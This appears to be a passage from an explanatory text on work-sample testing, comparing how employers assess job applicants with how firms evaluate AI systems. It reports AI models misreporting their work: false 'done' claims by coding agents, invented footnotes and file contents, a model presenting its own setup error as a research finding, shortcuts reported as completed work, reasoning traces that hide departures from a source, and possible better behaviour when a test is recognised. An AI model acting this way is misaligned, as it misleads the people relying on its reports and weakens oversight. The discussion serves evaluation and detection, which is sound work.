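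Next, the employer writes the scoring standard before anyone takes the test, because graders who have already seen an impressive product may write the standard around it. The standard should separate mistakes that make the work unusable from ones a colleague would fix in a minute. In a merge, a candidate who drops an order should fail the whole task, but might lose only one point for an oddly formatted date. The employer should also have a competent employee do the tasks. If the employee fails, the instructions or the standard probably need work.

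Finally, the graders practise by scoring the same few products separately, comparing results, and rewording any part of the standard that they interpreted differently. A program can replace them for some checks, such as counting records, but it will detect only the mistakes its author expected.

### Why a good sample still predicts only moderately

The revised estimate of work samples' validity is just .33. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) had already concluded that their validity was lower than people thought. Roth and colleagues re-examined the studies that earlier reviews had cited and checked, among other things, whether the tests were really work samples.

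Most tests are short, so luck matters. A mechanic who rebuilds one gearbox may be having a bad morning, or may happen to get a type he knows well. If scores on any two such tasks correlate *a*, a test with *k* tasks has a reliability of

*ka* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*)

With an *a* of .40, the reliability is .40 for one gearbox, .73 for four and .87 for ten. Suppose a perfectly reliable version of the test would correlate .50 with job performance. The actual test's correlation is .50 times the square root of its reliability, which comes to .32 for one gearbox, .43 for four and .47 for ten. Few applicants would agree to rebuild ten gearboxes, but the first few extra tasks help most.

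Adding more gearboxes to the test doesn't help measure the parts of the job that don't involve gearboxes. A good mechanic also notices that a machine sounds wrong before it breaks and leaves a clear note for the night shift, but the test gives him a machine he already knows is broken. The supervisor's rating used to validate the test is also noisy, so even a much longer and broader test would fall well short of a perfect correlation.

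Applicants also behave differently in a test, because they know someone is watching and they have to keep up their best effort for only an hour or two. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' usual speed, as recorded by the checkout scanners, with their speed when asked to process a standard trolley of groceries as fast as they could. The two speeds were only weakly related, so many cashiers who were fast in the test were not especially fast on an ordinary shift.

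Klehe and Latham (2013), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, connect this finding to an older distinction between tests of what people can do at their best and tests of what they usually do. Measures of knowledge and skill test people at their best, and a work sample mostly does too. A supervisor's year-end rating should mostly reflect usual performance, which also depends on motivation.

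Cascio (2001) treats the difference as one of the properties of job performance that matter under US government guidelines on employee selection. The kind of performance an employer should care about depends on the job. A plant may care most about a mechanic's best effort if it needs him to restart a stopped production line, but his best effort is nearly irrelevant if the job is to grease bearings every week for years.

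An AI system's test conditions can be better than its working conditions. A vendor might give the model extra computing time, or let it try several times and report the best result. If a model restores a database correctly in half its attempts, the best of four attempts will succeed about 94% of the time, but a customer who runs it once has a 50% chance of failure. The evaluator should use the settings, budget and number of attempts that the system will have in service. If the evaluator suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, mixing test tasks into the ordinary workload would give a fairer comparison.

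### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes research on trends in AI, began testing in 2026 whether AI systems could do that research. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that he and his colleagues had done before. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI system to do each one, and judged the results by whether he would use them.

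All three attempts failed. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the page's predictions were far from those of the original model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey but left out some of the survey's questions. After two rounds and about forty comments from Ho, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, which operates a web browser for its user, copied the main text of a finished article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click could have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

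One person had set the standard, graded the results and chosen the tasks, deliberately picking ones he expected to be difficult. The October test was more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that six leading models each did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

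*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and shown many examples of the house style, but it put in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

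In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own work sample.

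The count of zero passes slightly understates what AI can do at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If an evaluator drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look far from ready. A firm that wants to know how much of a job it can hand over to AI should keep the easy tasks in the count.

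GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 nearly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but on the work of Epoch's staff they averaged 65% and 82%, respectively. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, which can hide large differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the previous versions of the two models and found Astra two points ahead of Fable on the whole index but three points behind on software engineering. The index also leaves out work that is hard to score automatically, such as deciding which of ten findings to put in the headline.

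Some of the 17 points could be luck. Two equally good models might easily differ by 30 points on a single task. Over the 11 tasks in October, their averages would then typically differ by about nine points, so a gap of 17 would be unusual but not extraordinary. A customer whose work resembled Epoch AI's would still have good reason to try Fable 5.2 first.

### Why 65% of a rubric is a failed task

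Hong and colleagues point out that if an employee had submitted any of these products, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. A score of 65% also doesn't mean a model has done 65% of the work, because the items it met may have been the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment to evaluate other models. It gave them too small a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

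Setup mistakes are common in pilot experiments, and finding them is one of the main reasons to run a pilot. A careful researcher who saw that a fifth of the runs had returned nothing would look at a few of them, notice that they had been cut short, and raise the budget. Astra's more serious mistake was to interpret its own error as a fact about the models. A report like this could meet many rubric items, since it has an experiment, data and a clearly stated finding. But a reader who trusted it would form a false belief about the models, and would have been better off with no report.

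Products for paying clients have the same problem. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), a researcher named Sehwag gives the example of a window design that looks very attractive but has the wrong dimensions. No client would pay for it, however many other requirements it met.

The arithmetic is also unforgiving when a task must meet every item. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

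| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1 in 5,500 |
| 82% | about 2% |
| 97% | about 54% |

Real items aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the task will miss several at once, and one that understands it will meet many. Perfect products are therefore more common than in the table. But the table shows how Fable 5.2 could average 82% in November, against 65% for its predecessor in October, and still pass nothing. It also suggests that a small further rise in the average could suddenly make passes common.

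A product that meets 65% of the items can still save time as a draft. How much time it saves depends on how long it takes to find the mistakes, since the reviewer doesn't know which 35% of the items it failed. If an employee needs eight hours to do a task, but three to check a model's version and four to repair it, the model saves one hour. The firm should measure this by timing its own staff before counting partial success as a benefit.

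For some tasks, the evaluator can measure a result instead of checking items. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a model-training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique had produced, a figure that a well-written report couldn't have raised.

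### Two larger benchmarks

Few organisations can spend as much time on grading as Epoch AI did, so many will look at published work-sample benchmarks instead. Two of the best known give very different impressions of how close AI is to professional standards.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the human experts by February 2026. Ho argued that AI's muted economic effects at the time showed that the benchmark's tasks were too tidy, though slow adoption by businesses could also explain the muted effects.

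The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of freelance projects such as product designs, animations, architectural plans and web applications. Freelancers assembled the projects, and reviewers checked that the instructions and files were complete. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that, at the index's launch, a panel of 40 judges assessed the work as a reasonable client would.

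| | Epoch AI's tests | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | Staff, from their own work | Experienced professionals | Freelancers |
| Who grades | Epoch AI, by hand | Professionals in the same occupation | Human evaluators acting as clients |
| What counts as a pass | Meeting the full standard for an employee | Matching or beating a professional's product | Matching or beating a paid professional's product |
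| Result | No task passed (November 2026) | Parity with experts (GPT-5.2, by February 2026) | 16.1% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The last two benchmarks have almost the same rule for a pass, so the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference in their results. Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better on GDPval than GPT-5.2, but HCAMag reports that it scored 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the freelance work in that index involves 3D models, video or audio, and an AI system that writes excellent legal memos may be very bad at animating a logo. GDPval is more relevant to a law firm and the Remote Labor Index to a design studio, while the firm with the customer database would need its own test.

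An even split between graders who prefer the model's product and graders who prefer the person's also doesn't show whether the model's losing products were slightly worse or useless. A firm would want to see the worst tenth of the model's products before relying on the overall rate.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard. Import AI (2026) lists the July results as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety notes that the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, so better models may not account for the whole rise. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the 16.1% figure is probably out of date.

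### What hiring can't do: hundreds of tasks and repeats

An applicant might spend a day on a work sample. An AI system can do 400 tasks overnight, each in a fresh session, without getting tired or learning from one task how to do the next. This addresses two weaknesses of work samples for people, which are short and narrow.

More tasks make the estimate more precise. If a system's true success rate is 90%, its score on 10 tasks will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and on 400 tasks by about 1.5. But the extra tasks need to differ from one another. If the firm makes 400 merges by changing the names in one example, it will get a precise estimate of how the system handles that example, but not of how it handles merges in general.

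Repeating the same task can also show what kind of failure a system is prone to. Suppose two systems each score 90% on a set of merges. One fails any given merge a tenth of the time, apparently at random. The other always fails on the same tenth of the merges, perhaps because those customers have two addresses, and always succeeds on the rest. The firm can't tell the systems apart after a single run, but it can after 20. A check that detects failures and tries again would fix most of the first system's errors. Trying again won't help the second system, so the firm should send customers with two addresses to an employee.

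Repeating the task also helps with rare, expensive failures, but it takes many runs. If a system restores the database correctly 300 times in a row, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. After ten successful restores, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 26%. If a failed restore costs $2 million and the firm does one restore a year, a 1% failure rate would cost an average of $20,000 a year.

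Some tasks are too expensive to repeat many times. The June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a task in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, on which a single run cost $2,600 and took an AI system 19 days. Grading can limit the number of runs even more, since a system can write research reports far faster than an expert can read them. The firm can have a program check hundreds of restores and merges, and save its experts' time for a few dozen structural changes, where someone has to judge whether the new design will still make sense in a year.

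## Watching the work and asking the candidate to account for it

A finished work sample shows an employer whether a candidate succeeded, but not how. One mechanic may find a worn bearing by listening to the gearbox, while another replaces parts until the noise stops, which wastes parts. An employer can find out how candidates work by watching them or by questioning them afterwards. Software companies do both, and much of the research comes from that industry.

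### The live coding interview

As Behroozi, Parnin and Barik describe in *Hiring is Broken*, a software company typically screens candidates by phone or online, then invites the better ones to several interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. The interviewer sets a programming problem, and the candidate writes a solution on a whiteboard or in a simple text editor while thinking aloud. Companies like the format because they can reuse questions, score answers against set criteria and train new interviewers easily.

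Employers hope the talk will show how a candidate reaches an answer, such as whether she plans before typing and how she reacts when something goes wrong. *Asynchronous Technical Interviews* (Behroozi, Parnin and Brown, 2022) quotes the co-founder of an interview-practice site, who considers the process more important than the solution. Talking also lets an interviewer give credit for a sound plan that the candidate didn't have time to finish.

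Candidates are less enthusiastic. *Hiring is Broken* draws on comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Commenters complained that the problems had little to do with the job, that they couldn't use their normal tools, and that nerves made them forget things they knew. One man went blank on a topic he had taught his interviewers six months earlier. People with a grievance are more likely to post, but an experiment supports the complaint about nerves.

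*Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 48 computer science students were given a problem to solve at a whiteboard. Half were randomly assigned to explain their thinking to an interviewer as they worked, and the rest worked alone in a private room. Performance was roughly half as good with an interviewer present. According to SHRM's *how to fix technical interviews*, about a third of the students with an interviewer solved the problem, compared with two-thirds of those who worked alone.

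The researchers attribute the drop to "simply being watched". But NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills* makes clear that the students in the private room also didn't have to talk while they worked, and FOSSlife's *Whiteboard Coding Stress Reduces Performance by More than Half* reports that they explained their solutions afterwards. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an audience from the effect of talking while solving a problem. An employer would want to know which matters more, because the remedy for an audience might be to send the interviewer out of the room, while the remedy for talking might be to let the candidate work in silence.

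The 2022 follow-up came closer to separating the effect of being watched from the effect of thinking aloud. Another 24 students recorded their screens and voices while they solved a problem and thought aloud with nobody watching. Behroozi and colleagues compared this group with the 24 students who had faced an interviewer in the earlier study.

| | Alone, recorded | With an interviewer |
|---|---|---|
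| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Problem | One of four | A fifth problem |
| Explained their thinking effectively | 20 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sounded stressed | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Average share of tests their code passed | 79% | 53% |
| Code passed every test | 12 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The study gives some reason to think that people explain themselves better without an audience, but it doesn't show that they code better. The students who worked alone seem to have done better at both, but they had twice as long and worked on different problems, and the groups weren't randomly assigned. The scoring may also have favoured the students who worked alone. Fourteen of the 24 had problems with a yes-or-no answer, so even a faulty program could pass some tests by luck, while the students with an interviewer had to produce a number. If we count only programs that passed every test, the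 groups differ by two students.

Testing four groups on the same problem, with and without an interviewer and with and without talking, would separate the effect of being watched from the effect of talking. Meanwhile, an employer can reasonably let candidates work alone and explain their work afterwards, unless the job involves working in front of other people. An employer that makes candidates talk while they code risks turning away good programmers who can't do both at once.

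### Going over finished work

Tom Winter, a recruitment adviser whom SHRM interviewed, recommends giving candidates a real company problem that takes no more than a few hours to solve, then going over the solution with them. His advice comes from experience rather than an experiment. The interviewer can ask why the candidate made a choice, change a requirement, or introduce a fault and ask the candidate to diagnose it.

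Suppose the firm with the customer database is hiring a programmer and asks applicants to write a program that merges duplicate records. Nina and Paul both submit working programs that treat two records as the same customer if the email addresses match. Nina wrote hers, but Paul got his from a friend and read it carefully the night before.

The interviewer first asks why they matched on email addresses instead of names. Nina says that she tried names, but the program merged the records of a father and son. Paul says that an email address identifies a customer more reliably, since many people share a name. Both answers are good. Nina's includes a detail from the work, but Paul could have invented one like it. An interviewer who prefers confident, general answers might score him higher.

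Next, the interviewer tells them that some couples share an email address, and asks them to change their programs to keep each partner's records separate. Nina adds a check on first names to the part that compares records. She then notices that "Bob" and "Robert" no longer match, and asks whether a missed duplicate is worse than a wrong merge. Paul adds the same check near the end of his program, after it has combined the orders. When the interviewer runs both programs on a dozen records, Paul's still merges the couple's records.

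Finally, the interviewer secretly changes one line of each original program so that merging two records keeps only the second record's orders. The interviewer then tells the candidates that some customers have lost orders. Nina merges two small records, sees which orders disappear and finds the line in four minutes. Paul suspects the email comparison and is still rewriting it when the time runs out.

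The last two exercises are small work samples, so the interviewer can score the program instead of the conversation. They don't prove who wrote the original. A strong programmer could do well on both with a friend's code, and Nina might struggle if she had written hers a month ago or if the interviewer stood behind her. But a programmer who can change and repair unfamiliar code can do much of the job, so passing Paul would be a smaller mistake if he were a strong programmer than if he were a weak one. Leaving each candidate alone for 15 minutes would reduce the risk of rejecting Nina because she was nervous.

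### Whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer

An AI system will also answer questions about why it did something, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer, much like a candidate thinking aloud. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The Claude model's explanation that it carried the one was unfaithful, because it had added the numbers another way.

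One way to test this is to delete a step from the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results for 16 models on tasks such as school mathematics and judging whether a text is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better result, since Grok-4 did worse on the positive-or-negative task with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

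The steps may be true even when the figure is low. Someone who gives three reasons for disliking a film would still dislike it if we crossed one out, and a model may be able to judge a simple text without writing any steps. But a reader can't assume that a step affected the answer just because the model wrote it down.

Stated reasoning can also hide a decision to do something other than the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined what three older models wrote when they had to work faithfully from a source. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces, Claude Sonnet reasoned its way to an unfaithful answer, for example by deciding that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so, while its reasoning discussed the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time. Someone who had the original instruction could catch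 Claude's departure by reading its reasoning, but to catch GPT-4o's they would have to compare the output with the source.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. Its method is to show a second model a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict how the first model will answer a slightly altered question. The value of an explanation is

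accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This measure is useful to an evaluator, who mostly wants to know what the system will do next. An explanation can pass this test without describing the model's calculations, just as a mechanic's rule of thumb can predict which bearings will fail even if he is wrong about the cause. The two kinds of study therefore don't necessarily conflict.

A firm can't yet look up a standard faithfulness score for each product. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

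### Reports of work that wasn't done

Reports about actions are easier to check than reports about reasoning, because actions leave records. If a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) reports that all the tests passed, someone can check the record to see whether it ran them.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of those sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so the figure may not hold for other sessions. Some of the errors were minor, such as an agent reporting that a list loaded more items as the user scrolled, when the user had to press a "Load more" button.

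In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. These agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. A reviewer who saw the passing tests or the successful health check could easily have believed the agent's claim.

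Agents also sometimes invent results outright, as in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which describes an agent that made up the contents of a file it couldn't download. But such cases may be rare in current coding products. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software small coding tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, though two did so twice. Twelve clean runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. Parikh also counted only a few clear-cut kinds of misreporting, while Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in much messier sessions, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

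It is also unclear whether false reports are becoming more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found that 22.6% of the problems developers objected to involved misreported work. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell. Agents may have improved faster at coding than at reporting.

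### How much to believe "done"

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program could check whether the agent had completed the task. Agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 (36%) of those failures. The rate of false claims among failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

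A firm that reads "done" needs a different number, the share of such claims that are false. If the agents claimed success every time they succeeded, they made 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so 7% were false. That share is low mainly because the agents usually succeeded. On harder work, where half the runs fail, the same pattern of reporting would make 26% of the claims false, or 44% at Qwen's rate. Agents' reports are therefore least reliable on the difficult tasks that a firm most wants to know about.

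Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but people who admit they haven't finished are also usually right, and a firm takes little risk in believing them.

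Asking for honesty may help. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model worked on coding tasks where it couldn't pass every test. When the instructions told it to say if it couldn't pass them all, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it submitted the work as done in four of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem each time. Larger models on realistic tasks may respond differently, but the sentence is easy to add.

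Having another model read the transcript is less dependable. Advani tested five AI judges, and the best of them, given one real success and one false claim of success, would have picked out the false one only about 64% of the time. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program that counted words and phrases would have picked out the false claim about 83% of the time, but it would need new examples for each kind of work.

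Yang and colleagues got much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that human annotators had marked. When they had it compare each claim with the records, using their list of common errors, it caught 87%, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. However, the annotators had read the same records, so neither they nor the model could detect a failure that the records didn't show. Advani's judges had the harder job of inferring the state of a database they couldn't see. The firm can avoid this problem by checking the database directly.

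### Probes for an AI system

Changing a requirement works at least as well with a model as it did with Nina and Paul. After the model writes a merge program, the firm can tell it that some couples share an email address, then run the revised program on records that include such couples. The firm can try 30 changes like this, which would be too many to ask of an applicant. Half of them should start in a fresh session, where the model has the program but no record of writing it, because whoever maintains the program next year will be in the same position.

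The firm can also plant faults in 40 working programs and count how many the model finds and repairs. It should mix in some programs without faults, since a model that always reports a problem would otherwise get a perfect detection score.

An evaluator can also plant faults in the instructions. Parikh had a user insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted, and compared six replies from each combination of model and coding tool. Codex complied every time without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code and three other combinations never complied silently. Gemini 3.5 Flash did in three replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in another, so the firm should test the model in the software it will actually use. For the database, an evaluator might insist that a merged record keep only the newer orders when the written rules require both sets.

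To check reports against logs, the firm needs a log that the agent can't edit. For each claim that affects a decision, the firm should check that the agent took the action it reported, that it did so on the final version, and that the result belongs to the right database. A test that passed before the last edit doesn't show that the final version works. A program can do most of these checks, leaving people to judge vaguer claims such as "all duplicates handled".

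Asking a model "Why did you do this?" mostly tests whether it can write a plausible reason. In a fresh session, the model can only interpret the program as any other reader would. Even in the original session, it can reread what it wrote but not the calculations behind it. The firm shouldn't give credit for the answer, but it can test the answer as a guess, which is much harder to do with a person. For example, *Sample binary causal claims* marks an explanation of a model's behaviour as true only if changing the supposed cause changed how often the behaviour occurred.

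Suppose the model's stated reason for matching on email addresses is that the customers' names contained misspellings. The firm can correct the misspellings and run the task another 20 times. If the model still matches on email addresses about as often as before, the misspellings probably weren't the reason.

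## Checking confidence against results

An employer who has watched a candidate work can also ask the candidate how it went. Research on people suggests that the answer is somewhat useful for screening, but much less useful than it would be if good workers knew they had done well and bad ones knew they had done badly. In that case, asking would be a very easy way to screen candidates, and interviewers would be right to trust a confident manner.

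### How well people judge their own work

On the website interviewing.io, programmers practise technical interviews anonymously with working engineers. The interviewer scores the candidate's technical skill from 1 to 4, and the candidate rates their own performance before seeing that score. In *People are still bad at gauging their own interview performance*, Lerner compared the two ratings for about a thousand interviews. The candidates' ratings explained 18% of the variation in the interviewers' scores, compared with 24% in an earlier, smaller set. This is a correlation of about .42, so of any two candidates, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher interviewer score about 64% of the time.

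Candidates underrated themselves roughly twice as often as they overrated themselves. *Impostor syndrome strikes men just as hard as women*, a later post by Cat Hicks for the site, covers more than 10,000 interviews. Candidates' guesses matched the interviewer's score in 46% of them, were too low in 35% and were too high in 19%. The scale explains part of this, since someone who earned the top score of 4 can't guess too high, but Hicks reports that the findings held when she left out people at the top and bottom.

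Candidates may seem modest partly because interviewers rate them kindly, having little reason to be harsh with a stranger who is only practising. Candidates did judge themselves more accurately in interviews for real jobs, but those candidates had usually had more practice by then, and experienced engineers were more accurate in general. Candidates who had conducted interviews themselves were no more accurate.

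Lerner looked for patterns in the interviews where candidates gave themselves a 1 or 2 and the interviewer gave them a 4. Often the interviewer had kept making the question harder until the candidate got stuck, so a strong candidate remembered getting stuck. Others were upset about small errors that the interviewer didn't mind, such as a missing symbol that stopped the program from running. Candidates who thought they had done badly were also less willing to work with the interviewer. An employer can therefore lose applicants it wanted to hire, and Lerner recommends telling them promptly that they did well.

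Interviewing.io's candidates seem to judge themselves better than most people do. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .29 between people's ratings of their own ability and measures of their performance. For job skills it was .26. The correlations ranged from .09, for skills such as reading other people's expressions, to .63, for competence in a language. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of this variation. Someone who speaks bad French finds out quickly, but someone who wrongly believes they can spot a liar may never learn otherwise.

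People also rated themselves more accurately on a specific ability (.28) than on a general one (.18), which may partly explain interviewing.io's higher figure, since its candidates rated a single interview. Ratings made before and after the task were about equally accurate (.27 and .29), which is surprising because doing a task should teach people something about how good they are at it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people who already think badly of themselves find the same task harder, and so keep their original opinion. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few meta-analyses, so small differences between them don't mean much.

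An employer who wants to use self-ratings should therefore ask a mechanic whether he can align a motor, not whether he is good with machines. Even then, an applicant has a reason to exaggerate.

A correlation also can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If every mechanic at the food-processing plant overrated himself by exactly two points, the correlation between self-ratings and skill would be perfect. The ratings would rank the mechanics correctly but overstate how good each one was. To find that out, the employer has to compare each mechanic's self-rating with his actual skill.

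### Mixing invented terms with real ones

One way to check applicants' confidence is to ask them about things that don't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) gave people a list of 150 names and terms from subjects such as history, science and the arts, and asked how familiar they were with each. One in five was invented. Anyone who claims to know an invented term is claiming too much, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate test to prove it.

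Earlier researchers had simply counted claims to know invented terms. Paulhus and colleagues also used the answers about real terms, because someone who exaggerates will probably do so there too. They calculated one score for knowledge and another for the tendency to claim it. If *H* is the share of real terms that a person claims to know and *F* is the share of invented ones, simple versions of the two scores are

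knowledge = *H* − *F*

claiming = (*H* + *F*)/2

Paulhus and colleagues used a statistically refined form of each, which first converts the two shares to positions on a normal curve.

Suppose the plant gives three applicants a list of ten terms. Five are real, such as "feeler gauge" and "labyrinth seal", and five are invented, such as "Tessler gauge" and "counter-lap bearing".

| | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Knowledge | Claiming |
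|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | .80 | .40 |
| Marcus | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | .20 | .90 |
| Joe | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | .20 | .50 |

Marcus claims to know nearly every term, real or invented, so the five real terms he claims are little evidence of what he knows. His knowledge score is no better than Joe's, although he would have come first on an ordinary checklist. Lena claims fewer real terms than Marcus but can apparently tell them from the invented ones.

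The claiming score does not show by itself whether someone has overclaimed. Someone who recognised all five real terms and none of the invented ones would score .50, the same as Joe, without having claimed anything false. The plant should therefore also check how many invented terms each person claimed to recognise. It should use a much longer list too, because with only five terms of each kind, a single mistake changes the knowledge score by .20.

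In a preliminary study of 44 students, the knowledge score correlated .48 with an IQ test, and the claiming score correlated .40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Students got similar scores when they retook the test eight weeks later. Those who over-claimed in one subject tended to do so in others, which suggests that over-claiming is partly a habit.

### What over-claiming reveals about applicants

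The largest test on real applicants, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion's *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (2009), covered 17,368 candidates for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. The candidates filled in a questionnaire about their past experience, which asked about only three invented things: a form, a budgeting technique and a method of avoiding conflict. The instructions warned that the employer might check their answers and reject anyone who lied.

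About 24% claimed experience with at least one of the three. Only 2% reported how many times they had used the nonexistent form, but 21% claimed to have used "Johnson's Dyadic Approach" to some extent. Claims about the form were the easiest to check, so the difference may mean that people exaggerate where they are unlikely to be caught. But the question about the approach described it as a way to avoid conflict in teams, so some candidates may have assumed they had used something like it. One candidate wrote of the budgeting technique, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often," which is perhaps not quite a lie.

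The 109 candidates who made all three false claims scored .91 standard deviations higher on the rest of the questionnaire than those who made none, and .94 lower on a test of job knowledge. An employer that relied on the questionnaire alone would therefore have favoured people who knew less. Candidates who made just one false claim showed smaller differences in the same directions.

Other researchers have doubted that over-claiming has much to do with faking in job applications. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) reviews the disagreement. In one study, people pretended to apply for a retail job, and their claims to know invented academic terms were almost unrelated to whether they admitted to faking. In another, which also used academic terms but had people pretend to apply to a university, the connection was strong. Dunlop and colleagues suggest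 that people exaggerate their knowledge when they think it will help their application, and few would expect a shop to care about academic terms.

They tested this by asking 252 people to answer honestly and also as if they were applying to be an accounts clerk. Pretending to apply raised over-claiming by .75 standard deviations for terms related to the job, and by .43 for academic terms. Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller (2022), in *The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit between test content*, instead kept the list of terms the same and changed the job. Their 432 participants over-claimed general knowledge most when applying to be a science journalist, less when applying to be a psychotherapist, and least when asked to be honest.

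These experiments make a good case for using terms from the job, but the people in them were pretending. Among 519 real firefighter applicants, claiming to know invented items such as a "square-sided drill" was only weakly linked to other signs of exaggeration. For example, this over-claiming correlated .21 with how much applicants promoted themselves or flattered the panel in interviews. Some may have sincerely thought they had heard of such a drill.

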